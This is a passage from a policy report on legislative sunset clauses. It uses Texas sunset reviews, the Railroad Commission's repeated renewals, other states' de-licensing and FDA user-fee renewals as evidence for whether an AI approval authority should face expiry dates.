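Supporters of renewal can reply that industries also lobby over permanent agencies' budgets, appointments and individual rules every year, often when few outsiders are watching. The budget conditions that kept the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases, for instance, weakened an agency whose main statute remained in force. The estate tax also supports this reply. Senators were already voting on its repeal in 2000, when the tax was permanent, so legislators did not need an expiry date to keep both sides interested.

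Olson's theory also gives some support to a public deadline. Industries are strongest on narrow questions that nobody else follows, and a vote on whether a regulator should survive is easier for the public to understand than a change to its testing rules. But publicity does not guarantee that the public will take part, and by 1982 some state officials had found that they heard only from licensed professionals. An authority over advanced AI would probably attract more attention than a board that licenses barbers, at least at its first renewal.

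The reply is weaker against the pivotal-blocker problem. Lobbyists may spend as much on a permanent agency as on a temporary one, but the permanent agency keeps its statutory powers unless they get a bill passed. With a temporary agency, they can win just by preventing a vote on renewal.

### Review without automatic expiry

Kysar recommends that legislatures normally pass laws with no expiry date and amend or repeal them when they stop doing good. In theory, she argues, a law should expire when it begins to do more harm than good, but nobody can predict when that will be. For critics who still want regular scrutiny, legislatures can require a review, perhaps every five years, and leave the agency's powers in force whatever the reviewers conclude.

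In the numerical example, review without expiry keeps oversight at 3 unless the legislature and the committee agree on a change. A committee that wants 1 or 0 can no longer force a cut by refusing to act. But a committee that wants 3 can again refuse every improvement, as it could under any permanent law, because it no longer faces the pressure of an expiry date. The reviewers' findings can still change the result if they persuade or embarrass the committee.

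Kysar generally prefers lasting laws, but less strongly for emergency and experimental measures, where she expects fewer of the problems she describes. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her argument compelling for taxes but think she applies it too broadly. A first attempt at approving AI models would be experimental in many respects. Her argument is therefore weaker against an expiry date for a new authority than against one for an established tax credit, though someone who wants the authority gone could still block its renewal.

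Supporters of sunset clauses object that legislators can ignore a review that has no consequences. The Archbridge Institute studied state laws and concluded that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators must actively choose to renew. It found the most consistent gains where whole agencies faced expiry, although the size and duration of those gains varied considerably between states. Laws that make individual rules expire helped only if legislators actually examined the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted.

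Legislators can ignore an expiry date too, by renewing everything. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis on the economics of expiring laws, notes that legislatures rubber-stamped most of the early sunset laws when they came up for renewal. Temporary measures can also acquire defenders. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was very hard to repeal.

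A legislature could give a review more force by requiring itself to vote on the recommendations. But Kysar herself argues that Congress easily evades the procedural rules it sets for itself, which suggests that this requirement might not last. Congress could skip the vote, or even the review, and the agency would carry on as before. An expiry date is harder to evade this way, since Congress has to pass another law to stop it from taking effect.

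## Whether sunset reviews abolish or reform agencies

Since 1977, Texas legislators have had to pass laws to keep most state agencies in place, and they usually do, often with changes to the agency's statute. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a guide for the public, the commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programs. Legislators abolished 42 outright and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work.

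### How a Texas review works

Texas law sets an expiry date for each agency, and the legislature can renew an agency for up to 12 years at a time. The schedule covers 134 agencies and other bodies but leaves out most courts and universities. About 22 of the scheduled bodies come up for review every two years.

The agency first submits a self-evaluation describing its programs, its performance and any problems it sees. Agencies facing review in 2027, for example, had to submit theirs by September 2025. Commission staff then examine each agency for three to eight months. They interview its employees, study its records and take confidential comments from the public, and the law lets them attend closed meetings and read privileged documents. They publish their recommendations in a staff report.

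The commission then holds a public hearing, where the staff present their report, the agency responds and anyone may testify. About a month later, the members vote on which recommendations to adopt. Recommendations that need a change in the law go into a sunset bill, and the commission gives the agency its other instructions directly. The bill goes through both chambers like any other, and legislators may remove recommendations or add provisions. Mulverhill (2017), in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, an article for the state comptroller's office, wrote that the whole process takes almost two years.

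If the bill becomes law, the agency typically gets 12 more years. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind down, normally with its full powers, and its rules expire at the end of that year unless another law preserves them. Penalties already incurred and cases already under way survive, so a company cannot escape them by outlasting the agency. The same provision in an AI statute would give developers one less reason to stall as the deadline approached.

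The commission has 12 members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and the other public member. The public members and their spouses may not hold a licence from an agency due for review during the member's term, work for a business that such an agency regulates, own more than 10 percent of such a business, or lobby for a related profession. The Sunset Act does not apply these rules to the ten legislators, who hold most of the votes.

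The act also makes it easier for regulated firms to take part than for anyone else. A regulator under review must, as far as practicable, notify everyone it licenses about the hearing and ask for their views on its performance, but it only has to post a notice on its website for the wider public. A rule like this would tend to produce the one-sided hearings that some state officials complained about in 1982.

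The statutory criteria include whether the agency has achieved its goals, how well it handles complaints, whether it duplicates another agency's work, and whether a less restrictive method could adequately protect the public. Reviewers must also consider how the agency uses AI in its own operations. Thornton and Timmons (2015) report in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* that a 2013 law added a stricter test for occupational licences. Reviewers must now ask whether a licence serves a defined public interest and whether it is the least restrictive regulation that would do so.

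For this test, the act defines the public interest as protection from "present and recognizable harm" and excludes "speculative threats". That definition may suit a review of barbers or interior designers, whose work has a long record. If a legislature copied it for an AI approval authority, reviewers might have to disregard harms that no released model had yet caused, even though preventing them could be the authority's main purpose.

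### What the official totals measure

Of the 603 reviews, 7 percent ended in outright abolition and another 9 percent in abolition with a transfer or merger. These shares are rough because the guide gives 603 as the number of agencies and programs reviewed, while the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's web page *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives it as the number of reviews. The second is more plausible, because only 134 bodies are on the schedule and agencies return about every 12 years. Many agencies must have gone through several reviews, so the share of agencies that legislators eventually abolished is probably well above 16 percent.

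Abolition has also become less common. An older FAQ from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, with financial data up to 2013, gives lower totals, and Mulverhill's article gives totals from a time between the two.

| Date of the count | Abolished outright | Abolished, with work moved or merged | Savings and revenue gains claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | 37 | 42 | $946 million |
| 2017 | 38 | 46 | About $980 million |
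| 2025 | 42 | 54 | $1.1 billion |

Until 2013, legislators abolished about one agency or program a year outright. Since then, they have abolished only about one every two and a half years, perhaps because those easiest to abolish went first or because legislators came to prefer mergers.

The commission tallies the savings from its own recommendations. In older answers, it explained that the figures come from fiscal notes, which are official forecasts of what a bill will cost or save, not measurements of what happened after it passed. The commission expects its 2025 recommendations to produce net savings of about $135 million over five years, but that figure depends on one staff estimate of more than $147 million in savings. Legislators told the prison department to plan for placing inmates in rehabilitation programs sooner, and the staff calculated what the shorter waits would save. Without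 that estimate, the recommendations would show a net cost of about $12 million.

The same estimate accounts for most of the growth in the savings total since 2013. The commission once claimed an average return, over decades, of about $25 for each dollar spent on reviews, and it now claims $17. Based on the rounded totals, the return since 2013 is roughly $6 per dollar, nearly all of it from the prison forecast.

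The cost of a single policy can outweigh such savings. Langford (2026), in *DFPS ties high cost of foster care privatization to innovation*, reported that by 2030 privatized foster care is expected to cost Texas $135 million more a year than the state-run system did. The department responsible is now under sunset review. One year of that extra cost would cancel out the five years of savings the commission expects from its 2025 recommendations.

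The commission also reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. Mulverhill compares this with a passage rate of about 20 percent for bills in general, but most bills can fail without closing an agency. A sunset bill also carries many recommendations at once, so minor ones can pass along with the agency's renewal. And because 10 of the 12 commissioners are legislators, they can drop recommendations they expect their colleagues to reject.

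This seems to have happened in 2014, when the staff proposed ending licensing for six health occupations, including dietitians and radiologic technologists. The commission received about 2,500 comments on its proposals to deregulate or transfer health licensing programs. Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, report that the commission left the six proposals out of its final report. The proposals therefore could not fail in the legislature and lower the success rate. The dietitians' board later became part of the state's general licensing department.

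Some reforms were nonetheless substantial. In 2019, after a sunset review, legislators rewrote alcohol laws that had barely changed since 1935 and cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. They merged four mental health boards after reviewers found backlogs in licence applications and complaint investigations. In the 2021 and 2023 sessions they ended 68 types of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. None of this deregulation required closing a large agency, so the number of agencies abolished understates how much regulation the reviews have removed.

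Reviewers sometimes find too little regulation instead. *Texas funeral agency hit for lax oversight of body donations* (Langford, 2026) reported in November on a review that raised "serious concerns" about the stability and operation of the Texas Funeral Service Commission. Supporters of forced renewal hope for this kind of finding, but legislators will not decide how to respond until 2027.

### The Lottery Commission's abolition in 2025

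Texas legislators abolished the state's Lottery Commission in 2025, but the lottery continued. Sunset reviewers had found that the commission often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. Legislators were more concerned about couriers, companies that buy tickets for customers who order online. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025) reports that the commission allowed couriers for years, then suddenly moved to ban them midway through the legislative session. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick made a ban one of his top priorities, and some legislators wanted to end the lottery.

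Two sunset bills would have continued the Texas Lottery Commission, but neither moved forward. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a third bill, introduced unusually late, as probably the lottery's only way to survive. A bill analysis published by the Texas Legislature called the commission "beyond reform" and described a version of the bill that would have ended the lottery in August 2027 unless a sunset review continued it. The final law gave the lottery until September 2029, banned online ticket sales and moved the game to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

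The Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Lottery Commission Rule Transfer* shows that all of the old commission's rules moved to the department that took over the lottery on October 1, 2025. That department had often taken over the work of abolished regulators. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Agencies Subject to Sunset Review* lists 14 former agencies under it, including the barber, cosmetology and midwifery boards. A sunset review in 2020–21 found that decades of taking on new or troubled programs had stretched the department. The Austin Chronicle reported that the next lottery review must assess whether the department has enough tools to protect the game's integrity and is still the right agency to run it.

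Legislators could have abolished the agency through the same law in any session, but the expiry date probably strengthened the couriers' opponents. Anyone who wanted the lottery to continue needed a bill, and the only one still advancing banned online sales. The couriers lost their business in Texas, which is evidence against the view that renewal deadlines always favour industry. The deadline happened to fall when the Senate's presiding officer wanted to get rid of them.

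### When the sunset bills failed

Texas legislators normally pass a "safety net" bill, which gives a short extension, without other changes, to agencies whose own sunset bills have failed. In 2009 and 2017 that bill failed too, and the governor had to call a special session each time.

#### 2009: insurers keep the rules they had

The Texas Department of Insurance was one of the two largest agencies at risk of abolition in 2009. Since 2003, home insurers had been able to raise their rates by notifying the department, which could object only afterwards and in court. Consumer groups wanted the sunset bill to require insurers to get approval first. The Texas Observer's *Status Woe* reports that the Senate rejected this and passed a bill that kept the lighter system. The House never reached the bill because a dispute over voter identification had blocked its calendar.

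A two-thirds vote in the House could have brought the bill forward. The *Observer* reported that some Republicans preferred to let it die because voting with the insurers might have cost them their seats. Alex Winslow of the consumer group Texas Watch said that the industry "wanted nothing to pass". The bill's failure did leave insurers under the existing rules, but his remark is weak evidence that they killed it, since he was their opponent and they would also have been content with the Senate's bill.

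The other large agency was the Texas Department of Transportation. The commission had reported an "atmosphere of distrust" there, and many legislators began the session eager for reform. The House then added more than 100 amendments, and the bill grew to 344 pages. It failed in the final weekend after negotiators could not agree on a local fuel tax, and by then even some of the department's critics were glad that it did.

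The House also ran out of time for the safety net bill. The Texas Tribune (2009) reported that the House tried a quick fix the next day, but this ended the last chance to expand children's health insurance and did not prevent a special session.

Few people seem to have expected the agencies to close. Governor Rick Perry dismissed the idea in Insurance Journal's *Texas GOP Vows to Keep Insurance, Transportation Departments Open* (2009), saying "that's not going to happen". Legislators had spent two years reviewing the agencies, but in a two-day special session they renewed them for two more years without the reforms. Carl Isett, who chaired the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, told The Austin Chronicle that taking up the full sunset bills would have made the session much longer. Insurance Journal (2009) counted five agencies that received the extension, while the commission's *Summary of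 Sunset Legislation 81st Legislature (2009)* lists six.

As in the earlier numerical example, the threat of expiry stops working if the legislature can extend the old law unchanged. In 2009 everyone knew it would do so, so anyone who liked the existing insurance rules could let the reform bill fail without risking those rules.

#### 2017: the Medical Board as a bargaining chip

In 2017 the agencies at risk were the Texas Medical Board and four boards that licensed psychologists, social workers, counsellors and family therapists. Community Impact (2017) reported that the Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative House members, blocked the safety net bill before a deadline. That left the outcome to Patrick, who refused to pass the Senate's version unless the House accepted limits on property taxes and a "bathroom bill" restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use.

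The fallback was far more serious than the year of winding down suggests. The Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends* notes that the Medical Practice Act, which the board enforces, would itself have ended on September 1. The board could have stayed open for a year with no licensing law to apply. The Texas Tribune (2017) quoted Joey Longley, a former director of the sunset commission, as saying "Anybody, anywhere could call themselves a doctor". Community Impact instead warned that no new doctors could get a licence without the board, which would have been true if the board had closed but the licensing law had survived.

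Legislators argued over the same distinction. One senator objected that the House's proposed fix would keep the five boards open without extending the statutes they enforced. An AI law would need to specify in advance whether extending the approval authority also extends the duty to seek approval.

Governor Greg Abbott put the sunset bills first on the special session's agenda and said he would add 19 other items, including the bathroom bill, once both chambers had passed the sunset bills. The House voted unanimously for the renewals on August 11 (Associated Press, 2017), and Abbott signed them within hours (The Texas Tribune, 2017). The session gave Patrick a second attempt at his priorities, but it ended four days later without the bathroom bill he wanted.

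The leverage in this crisis came from controlling a bill that nearly everyone needed. No doctors' lobby caused the crisis, and the demands were unrelated to medicine. The argument that deadlines help industry is therefore too narrow, because anyone who can block a renewal can use it to bargain over any issue. An AI approval authority could come close to lapsing in a dispute about taxes or immigration, even if every developer wanted it to continue.

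#### 2019: the plumbers keep their board

Two years later, some plumbers did oppose their regulator's sunset bill, which would have abolished the State Board of Plumbing Examiners and moved its work to the Department of Licensing and Regulation (The Texas Tribune, 2019). The two chambers passed different versions and could not reconcile them. *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (The Texas Tribune, 2019) reported that the safety net bill also left out the board. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset Date for Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners* (2019) confirmed that the board and the plumbing licence law would end on September 1.

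The Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners was neither abolished nor transferred to another agency. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Extend Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners* explains that Abbott suspended the board's expiry under his disaster powers because Texas still needed plumbers to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey. The board remains separate today, and its next review is due in 2033. The plumbers who opposed the transfer got what they wanted, though quarrels between the chambers also contributed to the bill's failure.

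In all three years, officials rescued the regulators whose closure would have caused real trouble. The threat of expiry is much more believable for an agency that few people would miss. In 2009, legislators abolished the Texas Residential Construction Commission but rescued the insurance department.

### Evidence from other states

Few agencies closed in other states either, which is partly why many of them gave up their sunset laws. Thornton and Timmons studied the effect of sunset review on occupational licensing, where critics expected it to achieve most. They searched legislative audits and other records for occupations that a state had stopped licensing, and found eight cases nationwide in a 40-year period. These included watchmakers in two states and, in Colorado, egg candlers, who check eggs against a light. In four of the eight cases, attempts to restore the licence soon followed.

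Thornton and Timmons connect only two of the eight cases to a sunset review, both in Colorado. Courts ended licensing in two of the others. Across the states, reviewers rarely recommended an end to licensing, and legislators usually ignored them when they did. Hawaii's auditor advised deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and the legislature kept the licences each time. Maryland's reviewers recommended an end to forester licensing in 1982, 1992 and 2012, without success.

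Their main explanation is lobbying by the licensed professions, for the reasons Olson gave. They add that licensing boards usually pay for themselves through fees, so closing one saves the state little. They also cite the economist William White on a "ratchet" effect. A state that introduces a licence often exempts people already in the trade, so fewer newcomers enter and incomes rise slowly, whereas abolishing a licence lets newcomers enter at once and incomes fall quickly. Practitioners therefore fight harder to keep a licence than they did to get it. AI developers that had already paid for approval might defend the system for a similar reason, especially if it kept out smaller rivals.

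De-licensing became more common soon afterwards. Kukaev and colleagues found 35 cases in seven states between 2015 and 2020, but Rhode Island alone accounted for 20, all through one budget law. They generally attribute the recent cases to broad statewide initiatives, which suggests that legislators can cut regulation without waiting for an agency to expire. Nebraska and Ohio adopted new sunset reviews for occupational rules in 2018 and 2019, so late in the period that the count is weak evidence of their effects. Despite these results, Plemmons and Timmons still recommend mandatory sunset laws in *Occupational Licensing*.

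These counts measure only one kind of success and would miss a review that kept a necessary licence and made its board investigate complaints faster. They also provide little evidence about whether a review would make a lenient regulator stricter, which is the main hope for reviews of an AI approval authority.

### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of a sunset clause, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same agencies without one. Neither the two counts of de-licensings nor the Texas commission's totals estimate this. The 1982 survey recorded state officials' opinions. The fifty-state comparison of regulatory review does compare states with and without sunset provisions, but states that adopt them may already prefer less regulation.

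A better study would follow one kind of board, such as medical boards, in states that adopted or repealed sunset laws and in states that did neither. It would compare changes in licensing delays, disciplinary cases and harm to the public.

Texas legislators usually fix review dates years ahead, so researchers could also compare agencies reviewed in 2027 with similar ones not due until 2033. They would have to leave out agencies whose dates legislators had brought forward because of known problems, since those agencies might change even without a review. One example is the funeral regulator, which had a full review in 2019. Its next full review is due in 2031, but legislators ordered a limited one for this year.

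Even that study would mix two effects, because agencies under review receive both outside scrutiny and a threat of closure. Sixteen river authorities in Texas, which manage water in the state's river basins, could help to separate them. They go through sunset review, but the Sunset Act bars the process from abolishing them. If they carried out as many recommendations as agencies that can expire, outside scrutiny would account for most of the effect. The comparison would still be imperfect, because river authorities mostly run services rather than regulate companies. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and has faced repeated reviews and real expiry dates, is a closer match for an agency overseeing a few powerful firms.

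## How Texas's oil regulator fared in repeated reviews

The Railroad Commission of Texas lost its last railroad duties in 2005 but kept the name. It now regulates oil and gas drilling, pipelines, gas utilities and surface mining. Voters across the state elect its three full-time commissioners to six-year terms, an arrangement no other Texas agency has. Critics have long accused it of regulatory capture, mainly because the oil and gas industry pays for much of the commissioners' campaigns.

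Sunset staff reviewed the agency for the legislative sessions of 2011, 2013 and 2017. The first two sunset bills failed, and legislators kept the agency going with separate extensions. The third bill passed, but without the changes that had caused the most trouble.

### Who pays for the campaigns

*Running on Hydrocarbons* (2017), by Texans for Public Justice, Public Citizen and Sierra Club, has the fullest count of commissioners' fundraising. Three commissioners raised more than $11 million between 2010 and June 2016, 60 percent of it from oil and gas. The groups are not neutral, since all three had asked the sunset commission to limit this fundraising.

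Legislators depend on the industry much less. From 2013 through 2016, oil and gas supplied 6 percent of the money that sitting legislators raised. The wider energy and natural resources sector, which includes electricity, chemicals and waste disposal, supplied 11 percent, just behind lawyers and lobbyists, although the Texas Observer's *After Eight-Year Battle Over Reforming the Railroad Commission* ranked it first. Some legislators got a much larger share of their funds from oil and gas than average. For Van Taylor, vice chair of the sunset commission during the 2016–17 review, the share was 15 percent, the highest in the state Senate.

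Donations probably don't fully explain the industry's influence, since most legislators could probably have managed without 6 percent of their money. The industry's importance to the Texas economy also gives it influence. Todd Staples heads the Texas Oil and Gas Association, whose members produce more than 90 percent of the state's crude oil. In *Staples Testimony* (2016), he told the sunset commission that the industry had paid $13.8 billion in state and local taxes and state royalties the year before.

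### 2011: a fight over who should run the agency

Staff proposed the largest changes in the first review. In the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas Sunset Decision Material* (2011), they reported that inspectors found thousands of violations a year but that the agency took enforcement action on very few. The staff proposed replacing the elected commissioners with a part-time board of five appointed members and renaming the agency the Texas Oil and Gas Commission.

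They also wanted to move the Railroad Commission's enforcement and gas-rate hearings to the State Office of Administrative Hearings, which provides independent judges for other agencies. The commission used its own employees to hear these cases, and those employees answered to commissioners who took donations from many of the companies involved.

The sunset commission's members preferred a single elected commissioner to an appointed board. The Senate agreed, but the House wanted to keep all three commissioners and have voters choose the chair. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas Sunset Final Report with Legislative Action* (2013) describes the proposed change of leadership as one of the main reasons the two chambers never agreed on a bill. The Texas Observer instead blamed a deadlock over the hearings, which the industry wanted to keep inside the agency. Both versions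 of the bill would have changed the agency's name and restricted donations outside election years, so those reforms came close to passing.

Legislators then extended the agency for two years in a separate bill. They also adopted one of the staff's less contentious ideas, making the industry pay for most of its regulation through user fees. With the new money, the agency increased its full-time oil and gas inspectors from 87 to 97 by 2012.

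### 2013: the commissioners oppose limits on their fundraising

For the second review, staff gave up on changing the leadership and focused on campaign fundraising. Under their proposal, commissioners could raise campaign funds only from 17 months before an election until a month after it. They could not knowingly take money from anyone with a contested case before them, and they would usually have to resign before running for another office. Five of the previous nine commissioners had run for another office while still in the job.

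The final report lists who supported and opposed each proposal. All three commissioners objected to the fundraising limits, arguing that they should follow the same rules as other statewide elected officials. The Permian Basin Petroleum Association was the only industry group listed as opposing the 18-month window, but it supported the ban on donations from parties to a case.

The companies cared more about the hearings than the fundraising limits. Eight companies and trade associations opposed moving the hearings. The sunset commission's members dropped that idea in January 2013, before the bill reached the legislature, and asked instead for a rule against private contact between the agency's hearing examiners and its commissioners. So, at least in public, the regulators were the main opponents of the fundraising limits.

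The commissioners had told legislators that such limits were unnecessary. *Conflicted!* (2017), by Texans for Public Justice, Public Citizen and Sierra Club, quotes the chair, Barry Smitherman, as saying in December 2012 that "we self-police it". The three groups later found that commissioners were still accepting money from parties with pending cases, including the gas utility Atmos Energy while it had rate cases before them.

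The Senate passed the reforms intact, but they died in the House Energy Resources Committee. The Texas Tribune reported that the office of the committee's chairman, Jim Keffer, said members could not agree. Dennis Bonnen, who chaired the sunset commission and sponsored the reforms in the House, told the Dallas television station WFAA (2013) that commissioners had privately lobbied to weaken them. He also said he would rather pass nothing than weak reforms.

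Legislators did put the rule on resigning to run into another agency's sunset bill, but the governor vetoed it.

### How a separate extension removed the pressure

After the reform bill failed, the Railroad Commission was due to expire, and Bonnen tried to make that threat real by keeping the agency out of House Bill 1675, that year's safety net bill. He told the Texas Tribune that if the agency failed to get through sunset review twice, perhaps Texas did not need it, and other agencies could take over its work.

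On May 24, 2013, the Texas Oil and Gas Association urged legislators to extend the agency for at least six years, warning that uncertainty would have serious consequences for the state's economy. Its members had good reason to worry, because companies need the agency's permission to drill. The agency had issued more than 28,900 drilling permits in fiscal year 2012. The industry's plea suggests that legislators had leverage to demand stricter rules, as in the earlier numerical example.

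They did not use it, and the final version of HB 1675 extended the agency for four years without the fundraising limits. As with the insurance rules in 2009, opponents could let the reform bill die and then vote for the extension, so they never had to choose between accepting the limits and losing the agency.

To keep up the pressure, reformers would have had to block the extension as well as push their own bill. Few legislators would have wanted to be blamed for leaving the state's most important industry without a regulator, particularly when that industry had, according to WFAA, generated $12 billion in state taxes the previous year. While Bonnen was still predicting the agency's end, one senator said he was confident the legislature would solve the problem.

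Developers that needed an AI approval authority's permission would likewise have little reason to accept tougher testing rules if they expected legislators to renew the authority without reforms.

Extensions also put off the next review. In 2015 negotiators from the two chambers tried to delay the Railroad Commission's review from 2017 to 2023, though neither chamber's bill had included this. The Texas Tribune's *Chambers Settle Railroad Commission Squabble* (2015) reported that Senator Jane Nelson, one of the negotiators, blamed a crowded review schedule. Reed (2015), in *HB 3123 Conference Committee Report Defeated, Keeping Railroad Commission Sunset in 2017*, wrote that the sunset commission's own staff had asked for the delay, so it does not seem to have been the industry's idea. Cyrus Reed was conservation director of the Sierra Club's Texas chapter and strongly opposed the delay.

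The House rejected it by 90 votes to 52. Keffer, whose committee had let the 2013 reforms die, led the opposition. He had recently backed down in a dispute between cities and gas utilities because he expected the agency to face a full review in 2017. This makes it hard to call him simply the industry's protector.

### 2017: renewal without the disputed reforms

The third review, the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas Sunset Staff Report* (2016), found many of the same problems. The agency could not say how many severe violations had occurred in the past year or what share of violations were repeat offences. Companies must post bonds towards the cost of plugging their wells in case they go out of business, but in fiscal year 2015 the bonds covered only 15.9 percent of what the state spent on plugging. The agency had also never written the rule on private contact with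 hearing examiners, though it needed no new law to do so.

Staff again recommended a new name and independent hearings, but did not propose limits on campaign money. They noted in their report that legislators blamed such proposals for the earlier failures, and that frequent reviews had increased the desire for a bill that would finally pass. Carol Birch, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the Texas Observer that reformers had asked for less each time. The extensions had thus weakened reform in a second way, since each led to another review that began with fewer demands.

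The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that at a hearing in August 2016, Dan Flynn, a member of the sunset commission, asked its staff, "Why are you so angry at the Railroad Commission?" Staples supported renewal and said that a strong regulator was good for the industry, then went through the staff's proposals. The sunset commission's members voted on them in November after what Reed (2016) described as a 20-minute discussion. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Railroad Commission of Texas Sunset Staff Report with Final Results* records the results, which were close to what Staples's association had asked for.

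| Staff proposal in 2016 | Texas Oil and Gas Association's position | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agency's name | Neutral, but wanted it kept out of the sunset bill | Dropped |
| Move contested hearings to independent judges | Opposed | Dropped |
| Change the bonds that help pay to plug abandoned wells | Opposed | Dropped |
| Create quick penalties for minor violations | Opposed | Dropped |
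| Strengthen pipeline oversight | Supported | Adopted |
| Define repeat violations and publish their number | Considered current practice sufficient | Adopted |

Several members clearly agreed with the association already, so the match does not prove that it dictated the result. The members also adopted a few measures the industry had not asked for. The Texas Tribune's *Sunset panel passes on Railroad Commission name change* (2016) reports that Allen West, one of the public members, made a late addition telling the agency to use earthquake monitoring data when regulating disposal wells.

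The resulting bill, HB 1818, passed easily. The House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2017), an analysis prepared for House members, shows that the Energy Resources Committee approved it 12 to 0 and that the main oil and gas associations testified in favour. Supporters praised the bill for leaving out the issues that had hampered earlier bills. Opponents said that a sunset bill without significant improvements defeated the purpose of the review, and asked for a six-year renewal instead of a twelve-year one.

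The House voted 102 to 39 against making the agency consider a violator's record and financial gain when it set penalties. Senators rejected a searchable public database of violations, then passed the bill 29 to 2, according to the Sierra Club. Legislators did include a rule requiring the agency's contractors to check their workers' immigration status.

### What the reviews achieved

HB 1818 made some substantive changes, though one environmental lobbyist said it "basically does nothing". It gave the agency power to enforce damage-prevention rules on more than 46,000 miles of interstate pipelines, where neither Texas nor the federal government had been enforcing them. A new pipeline fee was to cover a $1.8 million shortfall in the safety program. The agency must also publish an annual enforcement plan that shows the number and severity of violations, how many major ones led to penalties or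 other action, and how many were repeat offences. The plan gives outsiders some of the figures that the 2016 reviewers could not get.

Separate legislation also helped. In 2013 legislators raised the limit on the state's oil and gas cleanup fund, which pays for inspections and well plugging, from $20 million to $30 million, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2012–2013* (2013). Previously, the agency had to stop charging fees to the industry once the balance passed $20 million, even if it needed more inspectors.

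The reviews also prompted some changes that did not require legislation. After the first review, the agency adopted higher penalties for repeat violations and moved its hearing examiners into a separate division. It did not adopt the rule on private contact that reviewers had asked for, but public criticism evidently had some effect even when the threat of expiry was weak.

Figures in the staff reports give a rough idea of how much enforcement changed between the second and third reviews.

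| | Fiscal year 2012 | Fiscal year 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas violations found | About 55,000 | About 61,000 |
| Formal enforcement actions | More than 250 | More than 262 |
| Penalties | $1.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Orders to stop production | About 9,000 | About 9,500 |
| Abandoned wells left to plug | About 7,400 | About 9,700 |

Penalties nearly doubled, but the agency still took formal action on fewer than one violation in 200. It mostly ordered companies to stop production until they fixed the problem. Stopping production can be expensive, but staff in the 2016 review found weak checks on whether companies obeyed and little sign that enforcement deterred violations. The growing backlog of wells is harder to blame on the agency, because oil prices had fallen sharply by 2015.

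### Before the 2029 deadline

Critics' main complaint, that the commissioners depend on industry money, has continued since the renewal. Virginia Palacios, who directs the watchdog group Commission Shift, reported a later count, made with Texans for Public Justice, that found oil and gas supplied 67 percent of the commissioners' campaign funds over six years. The periods and methods may differ, so this does not show that dependence rose from the earlier 60 percent, but it clearly did not disappear. The Texas Observer's *The Texas Railroad Commission Is A ‘Captive Agency’* reports that the two groups also examined the commissioners' personal finances and found that one still owned stakes in companies he regulated.

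The six-year renewal that opponents wanted would have brought another review in 2023, two years after a deadly winter blackout drew attention to frozen gas wells and pipelines. The agency was instead renewed for 12 years, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's web page *Railroad Commission of Texas* lists the next review for 2028–29. The agency still has its old name and will expire on September 1, 2029 unless legislators renew it. If they disagree about reforms again, they can pass a separate extension.

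## Approval systems that depend on renewal

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) authority to collect user fees from drug makers expires every five years, but Congress has never set an end date for the agency itself or for the rule that a company needs its approval before selling a new medicine. The EPA's review of new chemicals has a similar arrangement. In a third approval system, which covered voting rules in certain states until 2013, the duty to seek approval was itself temporary.

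### Medicines: a permanent duty and temporary fees

In the 1980s, drug makers often waited years for a decision because the FDA had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies agreed to pay fees for more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Congress has renewed the fees six times, and the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page says the current authority to collect them expires in September 2027.

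In fiscal year 2025, a company paid $4.3 million to submit an application that included clinical data, plus an annual fee of just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. User fees of all kinds provide about half of the FDA's budget and, by the agency's figures, about two-thirds of what it spends on human medicines.

If the fee authority lapsed, the FDA could spend the fees it had already collected but would eventually have to lay off reviewers. Companies would still need approval and would wait longer for it, so they need the renewal almost as much as the FDA does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) urges Congress to act well before the deadline.

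Before each renewal, FDA officials and trade associations negotiate how much companies will pay and how quickly the agency will work. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agreements contain performance goals, and Congress must then pass the legislation. The main goals are to decide 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority ones within six. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock starts 60 days after submission, so the limits are about 12 and 8 months from submission. A refusal or a request for more data counts as a decision. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses a deadline, but the agency must negotiate with the same trade associations again within five years.

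The talks cover the monitoring of drugs after approval as well as speed. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting on that monitoring, lists five agency staff and six industry negotiators, among them employees of Johnson & Johnson and Amgen. The FDA consults patient and consumer groups separately. At the seventh of these consultations, a 30-minute online meeting in May, officials confirmed that the negotiations with industry had ended (FDA, 2026).

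### Safety problems after approvals near a deadline

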